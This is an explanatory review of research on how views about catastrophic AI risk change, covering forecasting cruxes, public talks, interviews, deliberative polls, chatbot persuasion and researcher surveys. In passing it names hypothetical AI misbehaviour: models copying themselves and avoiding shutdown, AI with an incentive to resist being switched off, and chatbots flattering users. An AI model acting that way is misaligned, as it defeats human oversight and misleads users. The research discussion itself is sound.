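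A question scores zero if its answer would not change a person's estimate of AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial collab*, a public copy of the project's data and code, gives the example of Eve, a sceptic whose estimate was 3%. She thought there was a 15% chance that a cyberattack would kill or injure at least a hundred people before 2030, but such an attack would not have changed her estimate. Six questions scored zero for the median person in both groups, including whether the American economy would grow by an average of 4% a year and whether the US government would require tests of AI systems before deployment.

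### Why one of the best cruxes would close only 5% of the gap

FRI also scored how much each answer would reduce the disagreement between two people. Ideally, the two people agree about what an event would mean but disagree about whether it will happen. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine Alice, who puts the risk of extinction at 1%, and Bob, who puts it at 40%. Both would say 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and less than 1% if it didn't. Alice gives such growth a 1% chance and Bob gives it a 44% chance, so by 2030 they will almost completely agree.

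FRI found nothing close to this. One of its best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. FRI illustrates the crux with the median pair of participants on this question, under the aliases Blake and Yael.

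| Participant | Estimate now | Chance of such a finding | Estimate after the finding | Estimate without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (sceptic) | 0.2% | 15% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (concerned) | 22.9% | 31.5% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

They are 22.7 percentage points apart. The finding would widen the gap to 30.3 points, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake would hardly react. Without it, the gap would be 19.2 points. FRI combines their two forecasts of the finding into a single probability of 22.2%, which gives an expected gap of

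0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 ≈ 21.7.

This is about one point, or 4.6%, smaller than today's gap. FRI's own figure is 5.35%, because it measures disagreement on a logarithmic scale.

Even this small convergence depends on Yael being partly wrong about METR. If the chance of the finding is 31.5%, as Yael believes, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, because Yael's possible later estimates average to the current 22.9% (the martingale property) and Blake's average to almost exactly 0.2%. If Blake's 15% is right, the expected gap falls to 20.9 points. Two people can expect their estimates to converge in percentage points only if they disagree about how likely the crux is.

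The crux would also narrow the disagreement mainly if METR finds nothing. In that case, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to about 23% by 2030, because AI would have advanced for years without these dangerous abilities appearing. If METR does find them, the median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%, still far below the other group's. The sceptics also gave such a finding only a 1% chance.

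The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that a single question is unlikely to reduce a large disagreement by much, since if one could, the disagreement would already be smaller. The example of Alice and Bob shows that this is not always true. Two people can disagree a lot because they disagree about one future event, and they may have to wait to see whether it happens.

Some real pairs were closer to that ideal. The METR question would close 23% of the gap between a sceptic called Flint and a concerned participant called Riley. One of its two versions was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs. FRI also didn't ask how people would respond to several surprises together, which might bring them closer than any single event.

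### Disagreeing about what the evidence means

Economic growth seemed likely to be a strong crux. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year by 2070, compared with 2% for the median sceptic. But unlike Alice and Bob, the participants disagreed about what such growth would mean. Ten thought it would raise the risk of catastrophe, eight thought it would lower the risk, and four thought it would make no difference. Some saw it as a sign that AI was dangerously powerful, while others thought people could get that much useful work out of AI only if they had it under control. Learning whether such growth had happened would probably push the two groups further apart.

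The question most likely to divide the two groups was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their own risk estimates by 2030. Riley's estimate would fall from 30% to 15% if they did and rise to about 34% if they didn't. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered would not change their estimates either way. One explained that these researchers seemed to think very differently from him, so if their arguments didn't convince him now, a change in their views might not either.

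For both groups, the most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people they already trusted would change their minds. The concerned group would learn most from whether alignment researchers did, and the sceptics from whether the median superforecaster put the risk of extinction at 5% or more.

This could be conformity, but Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would more likely take such a change as a sign that important new evidence had appeared. Either way, an organiser who wants to know whether an argument can move sceptics should have someone the sceptics trust present it. If only alignment researchers present it, the sceptics may not change their minds because of who is speaking.

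### Similar worries about different centuries

At one participant's suggestion, FRI also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years: extinction caused by AI, the loss of at least half the population, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 on a ten-point scale. The medians were as follows.

| When one of these outcomes occurs | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
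| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| At any time in the thousand years | 30% | 40% |

The concerned group expected most of the danger this century, while the sceptics expected most of it later. This pattern is clear even though medians for separate periods need not add up to the median for the whole.

Both groups thought AI would probably become very capable. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 it would outperform people at thinking in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the concerned group gave 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. When FRI asked, the sceptics' median answer was 2450 and the concerned group's was 2045.

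Several sceptics argued that some important tasks would still require people and that robots would lag behind software. The sceptics also estimated a 20% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 but not be widely used, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

These answers show that differences about timing explain a good part of the disagreement. However, the two groups agree less about the next thousand years than the figures of 30% and 40% suggest. At least three-quarters of the concerned group were more pessimistic than the median sceptic about avoiding all these outcomes. The two groups may also have had different outcomes in mind. A sceptic who expects widespread misery in 2700 and a concerned participant who expects extinction in 2050 could both answer 35%.

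The two groups disagreed most about whether AI would want to kill people. The median concerned participant gave a 12% chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction by 2100, compared with 0.02% for the median sceptic. Sceptics argued that few of the goals an AI might have would require getting rid of humans. Concerned participants replied that whether or not a powerful AI cared about people, many goals would give it reason to take the resources they live on.

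### Different starting assumptions

The fourth explanation is that the groups had different worldviews. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from what happened to other species, such as the large mammals of most continents, when humans arrived with their greater intelligence. The concerned group also put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. Many sceptics thought such arguments were a poor guide to the future and wanted evidence of dangerous behaviour in real systems.

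This fits how the two sides responded to the cruxes. If most people who had thought carefully about alignment agreed on a solution that should work in principle, the concerned group's estimate would fall from 25% to 2%, while the median sceptic's would not change.

The Forecasting Research Institute's evidence for the worldview explanation comes mainly from what participants wrote while discussing AI, so it may partly restate the disagreement. Someone who finds the case for AI risk unconvincing will naturally say that long theoretical arguments are unreliable. The evidence would be stronger if the same people also distrusted long arguments about subjects such as economics or physics, and the institute lists whether they do as a question for future research. Starting assumptions can also change. The concerned participant who learned more about past extinctions reconsidered one and lowered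 an estimate as a result.

FRI also noticed that sceptics met more deadlines and spent longer on each question. This might reflect a difference in personality, but the sceptics had more to read, and FRI had chosen them partly for their conduct in an earlier project.

### A small group without a control

With 11 people in a group, the median is one person's answer. FRI also chose participants for their opposing views and their willingness to cooperate, so the results don't show how AI researchers or superforecasters in general would respond. People with moderate views might move more, since they may be less committed to those views. But if patient, paid and cooperative people barely converge, a less carefully run debate seems unlikely to produce more agreement.

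Regression to the mean is less of a problem than it might appear, because FRI selected the sceptics on their 2022 forecasts and the concerned group on their expected views, then took fresh estimates at the start of the project. Most of any drift back towards people's usual opinions should have happened by then. The lack of a control group matters more when judging the effect of events, because nobody can tell how far the reaction to GPT-4 would have lowered estimates without any discussion.

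FRI's narrow definition of catastrophe may have exaggerated the disagreement. One reader of its summary considered extremely bad outcomes about five times as likely as extinction, and found the focus on extinction potentially misleading. When FRI asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the median was 32% among the worried and 1% among the sceptics. The sceptics' figure was ten times their initial estimate of existential catastrophe, but the groups were still far apart. FRI would have needed to ask about permanent disempowerment before and after the discussion to learn whether it changed people's views on that.

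The journal *Risk Analysis* published a paper on the collaboration in December 2025. Peer review gives some assurance about the methods, but the paper covers the same project, so it is not a second test of whether long discussion changes minds. The estimates are also no longer current, since participants gave them in spring 2023.

### Scholars who worked with their critics

Adversarial collaborations are more common in psychology and economics, where the two sides can run an experiment together. Isch, Tetlock and Clark surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 such projects for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025). About 34% reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change, and 41% gave more complicated answers, such as that each side was right in different circumstances.

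The survey asked whether "either of you" had shifted, so the 34% includes some respondents who meant that their opponent had moved towards them. Five respondents thought their opponent had not moved far enough, and nobody said that the results had favoured the other side. People who suspect their theory is wrong may avoid these projects, and no one who had abandoned a collaboration replied to the survey.

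By a simple count, FRI's participants changed more often, with 15 of the 22 revising their estimates for reasons other than a typing error. But that count includes tiny revisions, while a psychologist asked whether her beliefs have shifted may mention only large ones. The scholars also had new data to respond to, while FRI's participants had only the news. One person who had refereed several of these projects had never seen anyone change their mind entirely, but said the results had not justified doing so because they tended to show that both sides had exaggerated.

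Philip Tetlock, who has long promoted adversarial collaboration, co-wrote both studies. The survey nevertheless acknowledges the method's limits. Isch and colleagues recommend that participants write down their beliefs, and what each possible result would imply for those beliefs, before the work begins. FRI's participants did much of this for AI. After the deadline for their cruxes at the end of 2030, anyone can compare their new estimates with the ones they said they would give.

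## Talks, interviews and citizen forums for people new to the arguments

The 22 people in FRI's adversarial collaboration had all taken a side on AI risk before it began, and most changed their estimates only slightly over eight weeks. People who have never thought much about the subject may respond differently. At a talk in March 2026, most attendees who knew only a little about the arguments changed their estimates in about an hour.

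### An evening at Harvard

The speaker was Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spent 13 minutes summarising the book's case that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin raised objections he had gathered from colleagues and from people in AI safety. One was that large language models may be better able to understand human values than earlier kinds of AI, because they learn from human writing.

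Audience members answered an anonymous survey before and after the event. The question was how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, assuming that outsiders largely left AI companies alone. People chose one of seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%. Of about 180 attendees, 129 answered beforehand and 113 afterwards. Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89 people.

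According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the median answer among those 89 rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The mean, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median makes the change look larger than it was, because 61% of people gave the same answer both times. Another 33% raised their estimates and 7% lowered them.

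The changes varied with how much people had already heard about the arguments.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised estimate | Kept it | Lowered it | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

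The remaining person had heard nothing. In the least familiar group, people who raised their estimates did so by about 20 points on average, or roughly one range. People with moderate familiarity changed their estimates less often, but those who raised them did so by at least 25 points on average. The fall among self-described experts came from two people. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate objections such as the one about language models, but two people are too few to support any explanation.

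Before the talk, the groups gave similar estimates. Afterwards, the less familiar groups gave higher ones. This difference came from how people responded to one talk, but someone who surveyed the audience only at the end might have concluded that years of learning about AI risk make people less worried.

Even this pattern is less certain than it looks, because respondents reported their prior familiarity only after the event. People who learned a lot from the talk might have decided that they had known only "a little" beforehand, and people who found nothing new in it might have said "a great deal". That would produce some of the gradient even if prior knowledge had no effect.

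### Why the audience moved

The Harvard event shows the effect of other people's arguments more clearly than the tournament or the eight-week collaboration, because news can't explain a change that happens within an hour. But it had no control group, and people who have just listened to Soares may feel pressure to agree with him, even if they answer anonymously.

The audience was also unusual, because its members had chosen to spend an evening on a book with "Everyone Dies" in the title, and many were already worried. Only 16 of the 89 had heard little or nothing about the arguments before. The results are therefore weak evidence of how people who were sceptical, or who had never taken an interest, would respond.

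Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If none of them changed their estimates, the average rise among everyone who took that survey would be about 4.4 points instead of 6.4, and lower still if some left early because the talk had made them more sceptical.

Kestin and Soares calculate that the results are 3,734 times more likely if people tended to move upward at the observed rate than if rises and falls were equally likely. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the direction of movement. The calculation doesn't help to distinguish the effect of a good argument from that of a persuasive speaker, since either would move people upward.

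They also found that people who raised their estimates tended to become more confident in them, and took this as a sign that people had genuinely updated their beliefs. On a five-point scale, confidence rose by 0.8 points among those who had known a little beforehand, compared with 0.3 across the whole audience. But successful one-sided persuasion would also make people more confident in their new view. Newcomers who have heard one advocate for an hour might reasonably become less confident, because they now know the question is more complicated than they thought.

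The martingale property gives another reason for caution. Anyone who attends a talk by Soares can guess which way he will argue, and should allow for that before he starts. A six-point rise might mean that the audience failed to do this, or that his arguments were better than people expected, which could move many of them in the same direction at once. One event isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

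The answers also assume that companies proceed unimpeded, so a higher answer doesn't necessarily mean a higher overall estimate of the risk. Suppose a woman raises her answer from 50% to 70%, but the discussion also convinces her that governments are more likely to step in than she had thought. She lowers her estimate of the chance of unimpeded development from 80% to 50%, and still puts the risk with government intervention at 10%. Her overall estimate falls from 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42% to 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10% = 40%. She would count among those who became more worried, although she now thinks a catastrophe slightly less likely.

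Soares and Kestin, the two people on stage, also wrote the paper analysing the event's effect. The paper discloses this, gives its survey questions in full and lists many of the limitations. Still, Soares has an obvious interest in showing that his arguments persuade people. The Harvard survey also had no follow-up, so the rise might have faded within a week. An independent team could repeat the survey at Soares's talks and at talks by well-known sceptics, then ask everyone again three months later.

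Agreement on policy had less room to increase, because 93% of the audience already agreed before the event that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Afterwards, 96% agreed, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%. In a July 2023 YouGov poll, 70% of American voters agreed with the same statement.

### Conversations with AI researchers

One older project did follow up with participants months later. In February and March 2022, before ChatGPT existed, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates presented two arguments and asked the researchers what they thought. One was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended. The other was that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from shutting them down.

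Five or six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. *Predicting research interest in AI alignment* reports that 51% said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. Only four people didn't reply, so their absence can hardly have distorted the result.

The answers are harder to interpret. Gates asked only whether there had been a lasting effect, so a researcher who came away more sceptical could have said yes. Some may also have said yes out of politeness, since Gates had interviewed them. Of the 19 who had said during the interview that they hadn't changed their minds about anything, about seven still reported a lasting effect, which may have been a new interest in the subject rather than a new opinion.

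During the interviews, 24 of the 58 researchers who answered (41%) said they had changed their minds about something. That share is probably too high for the whole group, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to have changed their minds. Researchers who said yes were considerably more likely to report a lasting effect months later (correlation 0.49). So an organiser who can't run a follow-up can learn something by asking people at the end whether they changed their minds, though asking for estimates would be more informative.

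Gates also saw signs that the interviews affected people new to AI safety more, which fits the Harvard result, but considered the evidence too messy to be sure. Otherwise it was hard to predict whom a conversation would affect. Researchers who found the arguments valid were no more likely than others to report lasting changes, and none of those who did something new at work had said in the interview that they would be interested in working on AI alignment.

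### Reading one article

An article is cheaper than an interview and can reach far more people. In an older series of surveys, described in *AI X-risk in the News*, people rated their concern about AI from 0 to 10 before and after they read or watched a news item about existential risk. For an item from *The Economist*, the median rating rose by more than 2.5 points. The analysis suggests that people respond more to outlets they trust, though the *Economist* item may just have been more alarming or better written.

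Noah Wilson, who argues for more public outreach on AI risk, ran a pilot study with an explainer that takes three minutes to read. It used an analogy by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which a child inherits a huge company and has to hire an adult to run it but can't tell which candidates are honest. After reading it, 52% of people were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI, and 56% were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation.

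These results show how quickly people's answers can change, but three minutes is hardly enough time to weigh reasons at length. Readers also rated how concerned they were rather than estimating a probability, and when they gave their second rating, they knew they had just read something meant to worry them. The figures don't show whether people were still worried a month later.

*Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* summarises an Oxford master's dissertation on why such messages work, which tested different emotional appeals on 1,200 Americans. Fear and the credibility of the message mattered most for how risky people thought AI was. Convincing people that regulation would work seemed even more important for gaining their support for it.

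If fear raises people's perception of risk, they may give a higher estimate after an article or a talk without being convinced by its reasoning. The dissertation also gives a reason to measure risk estimates and policy views separately. Someone can start to support a law because she has learned that it would be effective, even if she thinks the danger is no greater than before.

### How a deliberative poll works

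Deliberative polls are meant to avoid two problems with the Harvard event, where the audience chose to attend and the speaker was arguing for a position. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the late 1980s. Participants are chosen at random, receive balanced briefing material checked by experts on different sides, and put their questions to a panel of experts who disagree with each other.

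Unlike in a debate, moderators are trained not to express opinions, and nobody asks the participants to reach agreement or persuade one another. On Stanford University's online platform, which Gelauff and colleagues helped to build, software moderates groups of 8 to 15 people. It manages the speaking queue, privately prompts quiet members to speak, and can suggest arguments that the group has barely discussed.

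Participants still choose whether to accept the invitation, so some self-selection remains. One way to deal with this is to recruit a single sample and randomly assign each half a different topic, as Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues did in Norway. Each half then serves as the control group for the other. An organiser could have one half discuss AI risk and the other discuss pandemics or housing.

Deliberative polls have sometimes changed opinions greatly. *Can deliberation save democracy?* (Bzdek) describes America in One Room, which brought 523 Americans to Dallas in September 2019. Among Republicans, support for forcing undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries fell from 79% to 40%. Many had worried about crime and unpaid taxes, and in the discussions they learned that undocumented immigrants do pay some taxes and have low crime rates. Among Democrats, support for giving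 every newborn a government bond fell from 62% to 21% after they looked at the cost.

Democrats and Republicans moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals that most divided them. In Boulder and Colorado Springs, by contrast, like-minded groups became more extreme. The Dallas groups were politically mixed and worked from shared briefing material, and either could explain the difference.

Deliberation does not always shift opinion much. In 2017 South Korea held a deliberative poll on whether to finish building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Excluding undecided panel members, 57.0% initially wanted construction to resume, compared with 59.3% after presentations and study materials and 59.2% after three days of deliberation. Switches in opposite directions may have cancelled out.

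### Citizens deliberating about AI

AI has become a common subject for these exercises. Gelauff and colleagues list 54 deliberations with at least 100 participants up to December 2025, and at least eleven of them were about AI. The table shows six of the AI deliberations. The last column is the total time people spent in the discussion rooms divided by the number of people who had a place in at least one room.

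| Date | Country | Topic | People | Average time in discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 (history) | Four countries | Generative AI | 1,602 | 2.0 hours |
| March 2024 (history) | Taiwan | AI regulation | 468 | 1.2 hours |
| October 2024 (history) | Five countries | AI agents | 911 | 2.0 hours |
| September 2025 | United States | AI policies | 186 | 2.0 hours |
| November 2025 | India, United States | AI agents | 535 | 1.7 hours |
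| November 2025 | India, United States | Frontier AI and AI wearables | 600 | 1.7 hours |

The averages include people who missed sessions, and they leave out time spent reading or listening to experts. Even so, two hours of discussion is far less than the 80 hours the median sceptic spent on FRI's collaboration. These polls show how people respond to a short, balanced introduction, so they are more useful for judging a public event than for judging months of reflection.

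The October 2023 poll was a forum that Meta held on chatbots. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) reproduces questions from it. Participants rated on a scale how much they supported or opposed, for example, letting chatbots use people's past conversations without telling them, and letting users use a chatbot in a relationship with someone who doesn't know about it.

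The 34 proposals that Hewitt and colleagues took from the forum are about how chatbots should behave, such as which sources they should cite and how predictable they should be. A change in someone's answers therefore shows a change in policy views and can't be converted into an estimate of the probability of catastrophe. Of these public exercises, only the Harvard survey is known to have asked for that probability before and after.

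Citizens' assemblies are even less suited to measuring changes in people's views. In an assembly, randomly chosen people study an issue together and write recommendations. In early 2024, for example, Belgium brought together 60 residents to advise on AI policy in the European Union. Recommendations show what a group could agree on, but not how much each member's views changed, unless the organisers also survey members privately at the start and end.

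Adding a question about catastrophe to a deliberative poll would be easy. Organisers could ask it alongside the policy questions, using the wording from the survey of AI researchers so that the public's answers could be compared with the researchers'. Writing a fair briefing would be harder. A dispute over a reactor has two obvious sides, but expert estimates of AI catastrophe run from almost zero to near certainty. Giving equal space to Soares and to someone who thinks the danger is negligible might suggest that the truth lies near the middle. If the briefing gave more space to whichever view most researchers hold, critics could say that the organisers had settled the question in advance.

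### Telling informed change from persuasion

If a talk, an article and a deliberative poll all raised people's estimates by ten points, observers might trust the poll's result more because of how people reached it. Hewitt and colleagues use this intuition to test chatbots, asking whether people who discuss a policy with a chatbot change their views in the same direction as people who discussed it in a deliberative poll.

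They give three reasons for using deliberative polls as the standard. People with opposing politics can accept the procedure without agreeing on what the outcome should be. Participants learn facts and hear objections they would otherwise miss. When participants change their minds, they do so mostly because they find the reasons convincing, not because somebody has steered them.

The experiment involved 4,088 Americans and 65 policy proposals from four earlier polls, including America in One Room and the Meta forum. Each person rated several proposals on one topic, talked to one of six chatbots, and rated the proposals again. Three-quarters discussed the topic with the chatbot, while the rest, a control group, discussed travel. Conversations about the proposals lasted ten minutes on average.

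The study compares average changes in support. For example, if a deliberative poll increased support for nuclear power and reduced support for a tax cut, a chatbot would match it by moving people the same way on both. Hewitt and colleagues found a statistically significant positive association between the two sets of changes, both for proposals about chatbots and for those on other American policies. They found no such association among people who had talked about travel, so using a chatbot or answering twice doesn't by itself explain the result.

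The chatbot results only partly resembled those of the deliberative polls. The polls had brought Democrats and Republicans closer together by an average of 0.31 points on a 0-to-10 scale, while conversations with chatbots left the gap about the same. The conversations also slightly widened the overall spread of opinion, which the polls had narrowed, although the difference from the control group could have been due to chance. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that chatbots flatter their users' existing views more than a person with different politics would, but they did not test this.

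People rated some of the six chatbots as clearly more accurate, compelling and enjoyable than others, but all six shifted opinions by similar amounts, so the ratings were a poor guide to influence. The satisfaction forms that organisers of public events often rely on may be just as poor a guide to whether anyone changed their mind for good reasons.

A change in opinion that matches a deliberative poll isn't necessarily informed. A chatbot might move people in the same direction by different means, and the poll itself could be wrong. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that somebody has to choose the briefing material, and that a chatbot could sometimes do better than the poll by supplying a fact the participants never heard. Polls also go out of date. The researchers left out subjects such as immigration because the relevant information had changed within a few years, and the facts about AI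 change faster.

Applying this test to AI risk would first require a deliberative poll that asked for probabilities. Suppose three random groups start with an average estimate of 20%. One hears only a worried speaker and ends at 40%, one hears only a sceptic and ends at 10%, and one goes through a balanced deliberation and ends at 25%. The worried speaker raised the estimate four times as much as the deliberation did, and most of the extra increase probably came from hearing only one side. The sceptic lowered the estimate, which is the wrong direction by this standard because balanced deliberation raised it.

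A simpler check is to have everyone hear both speakers in random order. If people who heard the worried speaker last give much higher estimates than those who heard that speaker first, they are responding to whoever spoke most recently. Organisers can also test what people learned by asking them to state the best argument against their own view or to answer factual questions about AI systems. Someone who has raised her estimate by 30 points and can explain the main objection to it is more likely to have made an informed change than someone who remembers only that the speaker was frightening.

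### Simulated citizens

Deliberative polls are expensive. If AI models could play the participants, an organiser could try out different briefings on thousands of simulated citizens before inviting real ones. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tested this idea against the South Korean reactor poll.

The researchers used each of six language models to simulate 498 citizens from the records of people who had answered the poll's first survey. The model received each person's age, sex, province, occupation and party affiliation. The simulated citizens gave an initial opinion, read short summaries of both sides' arguments, and debated in groups of six for three rounds.

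The simulated panels differed from the real panel at every stage. Depending on the model, between 29% and 89% of simulated panellists initially wanted construction to resume, compared with 57% of the real panel. Reading the summaries reduced support in five of the six models, while the real panel's support rose slightly after its own information stage. After the debates, every simulated panel had a majority for halting construction, whereas the real panel had favoured resuming it by 59% to 41%.

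Jang and colleagues also ran a version in which each simulated citizen spoke for three rounds without seeing what anyone else had said. The final results were within nine percentage points of those from the debates, so much of the apparent persuasion didn't depend on other participants. The researchers also presented the same counterargument under different labels. Simulated citizens were less likely to change sides when it was attributed to a fellow participant than when it had no source. When it was labeled as their own earlier statement, between 81% and 93% changed sides.

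The models could all correctly identify the real panel's recommendation to resume construction, but this didn't improve their performance. Giving the power plant a fictional name made little difference either.

In separate debates about environmental and family policy, the transcripts looked convincing, with simulated citizens replying to one another, giving reasons for both sides and often changing position. But on most measures of discussion quality, groups in which nobody changed sides scored at least as well as groups in which someone did. A high score for respectful, well-reasoned discussion therefore doesn't show that the discussion influenced anyone, and the same caution applies to scores for human groups.

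The test could have given the models more to work with. The simulated panel had only summaries and three short rounds, while the real one had three days, expert presentations and moderators. The profiles also gave just five facts about each person, which leaves out most of what shapes an opinion. Richer profiles and longer discussions might do better, but for now a simulated panel's estimate of AI risk would not replace asking people.

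Jang and colleagues see more promise in using simulated debates to find arguments. The simulated citizens gave varied reasons for both sides, and the number of distinct reasons nearly doubled during the debate. Someone preparing a briefing on AI risk could use such a debate to look for objections that the experts had forgotten, then ask real sceptics and worriers whether the list includes their own reasons.

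## Surveys of those who have thought longer, and of the same people over time

Some people have thought about AI risk for years, longer than an hour-long talk or a deliberative poll of a few days allows. Experimenters can't assign people to years of thought, so researchers have instead compared people who say they have thought about the subject a lot with people who say they haven't.

### Researchers who had thought more

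In their 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Researchers who answered "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a median estimate of 9% for the risk of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, compared with 5% among those who answered "a little" or "very little". According to AI Impacts, "a little" meant the subject had come up in conversation a few times, and "a lot" meant someone had thought enough to have their own views. The civil servant's precaution was worth buying above 6%, so the typical researcher would have bought it only in the group that had thought more.

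The real difference may be smaller than it looks. People tend to give round numbers such as 5% or 10%, so the median can jump from one to the other when only a few more people choose the higher answer.

Grace and colleagues also report a far larger difference on how likely human-level AI was to have an "extremely bad" long-run effect, but it is probably a mistake. In one table, 71% of those who had thought more put this chance above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought less. Another table gives both groups a median of 5%, which is impossible if 71% of one group answered above 10%. The two percentages also imply that about 1,000 people in these groups answered above 10%, which is nearly everyone in the survey who gave at least 10%. That would leave almost nobody among the 970 or so who had thought a moderate amount about the subject.

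Two figures were probably swapped. The same table shows that 41% of those who had thought more gave an "extremely good" effect a chance above 10%. If 41% is the figure for bad outcomes and 71% the figure for good ones, the totals fit. The gap in worry would then be 41% against 34%, and those who had thought more would also be slightly more hopeful. The discrepancy matters because Grace and colleagues cite the table when they argue that seeing examples of very rare events would be unlikely to make researchers lower their estimates drastically, as it did with the public.

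### Knowing the arguments

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked participants what they knew rather than how much they had thought about AI risk. The 111 participants, mostly academics, rated their familiarity with four ideas from AI safety and four from ordinary machine learning. Sixty-three percent had never heard of instrumental convergence, one of the safety ideas, or had only heard the name. The participants least concerned about catastrophe were also the least familiar with the safety ideas.

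Field found two clusters of opinion. Participants in the first saw AI as a tool that people could always switch off, and tended to think that others overstated the risks. Those in the second expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself, and they knew more of the safety literature.

The sample makes these correlations hard to interpret. About a tenth of those invited replied, and the roughly ten safety researchers among them came mostly from a single fellowship programme. On a five-point scale, the safety researchers' average agreement that people overstate catastrophic risks was 1.57, compared with 3.27 among academics and 3.57 among people in industry. They know all the terms and work on the problem professionally, so in a sample this small they could account for a good part of a correlation. Repeating the analysis without them would be an easy way to check this.

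The list of ideas also comes mainly from people worried about AI risk. It includes "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal to give an AI the goals that people would have if they knew more and had thought longer. A sceptic could study the limits of machine learning for years without encountering that phrase. Field also found that the most concerned participants were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning. If the first correlation proved that knowledge makes people worry, this one would prove that it reassures them.

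### What could cause the gap

Thinking about AI risk may raise people's estimates of it. But people who are already worried may also choose to think about it more, as Grace and colleagues point out. Or something else may cause both the thinking and the higher estimates. For example, a researcher who works on the most advanced language models may hear about the risks every day at work and also see progress that outsiders don't.

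A gap of this size could arise without anyone changing their mind, if more worried researchers are more likely to take an interest in the subject. Suppose 600 researchers would put the risk at 5% and 400 would put it at 10%, however long they thought about it. If 30% of the less worried and 60% of the more worried take an interest, the interested group contains 180 people at 5% and 240 at 10%, so its median is 10%. The uninterested group contains 420 at 5% and 160 at 10%, so its median is 5%.

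People who reject the argument quickly would widen the gap further. Someone who spends an afternoon on it, finds what she thinks is a fatal flaw and goes back to work will probably say she has given it "a little" thought.

Repeated surveys could help separate these causes. If thinking raises estimates, then among people who start at 5%, estimates should rise most for those who think most about the question over the next year. If worry prompts thinking, people who start at 20% should later read more about it than people who start at 2%. A shared cause, such as working at a leading company, is harder to rule out because it could produce both patterns. Ruling it out would require an experiment that chooses at random who spends time on the question.

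Field included a small experiment of this kind. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements, read a randomly chosen passage, and rated the statements again. Three of the passages were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. With fewer than 30 people per passage, the experiment could have reliably detected only a large effect, and reading one passage is a poor proxy for years of thought.

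Whatever causes the gap, researchers can be concerned about AI risk without having thought about it for long. AI Impacts notes that those who had at most discussed the subject a few times gave the same median estimate, 5%, as the whole sample.

### Four surveys with four samples

AI Impacts has asked AI researchers nearly identical questions four times. The results are a good record of how opinion in the field has changed.

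| Survey | Respondents | Year by which machines have a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task | Risk of extinction or similar disempowerment from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | Median 5% (for an "extremely bad" outcome) |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | Median 5%, mean 15.7% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |

OpenAI released ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Researchers' expected date for machines that outperform people at everything moved 13 years earlier, but their median risk estimate did not change. On the broader question about "extremely bad" outcomes, the mean fell from 14% to 9%. Over the following year, the expected date moved only five years earlier, but the median risk estimate doubled.

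If news about AI's abilities immediately raised estimates of risk, the rise should have come in 2023. Perhaps researchers needed a year to think through what faster progress might mean. Public arguments about AI may have reached them slowly, or the later sample may have contained a larger share of worried people.

The doubling of the median also exaggerates the change. Portfolio reports that in 2024, 51% of researchers gave an estimate of at least 10% when AI Impacts combined three wordings of the question. In 2023 the share was between 41% and 51%, depending on the wording. A small increase in that share was therefore enough to move the median from one round number to the next. The mean rose by only 2.1 percentage points.

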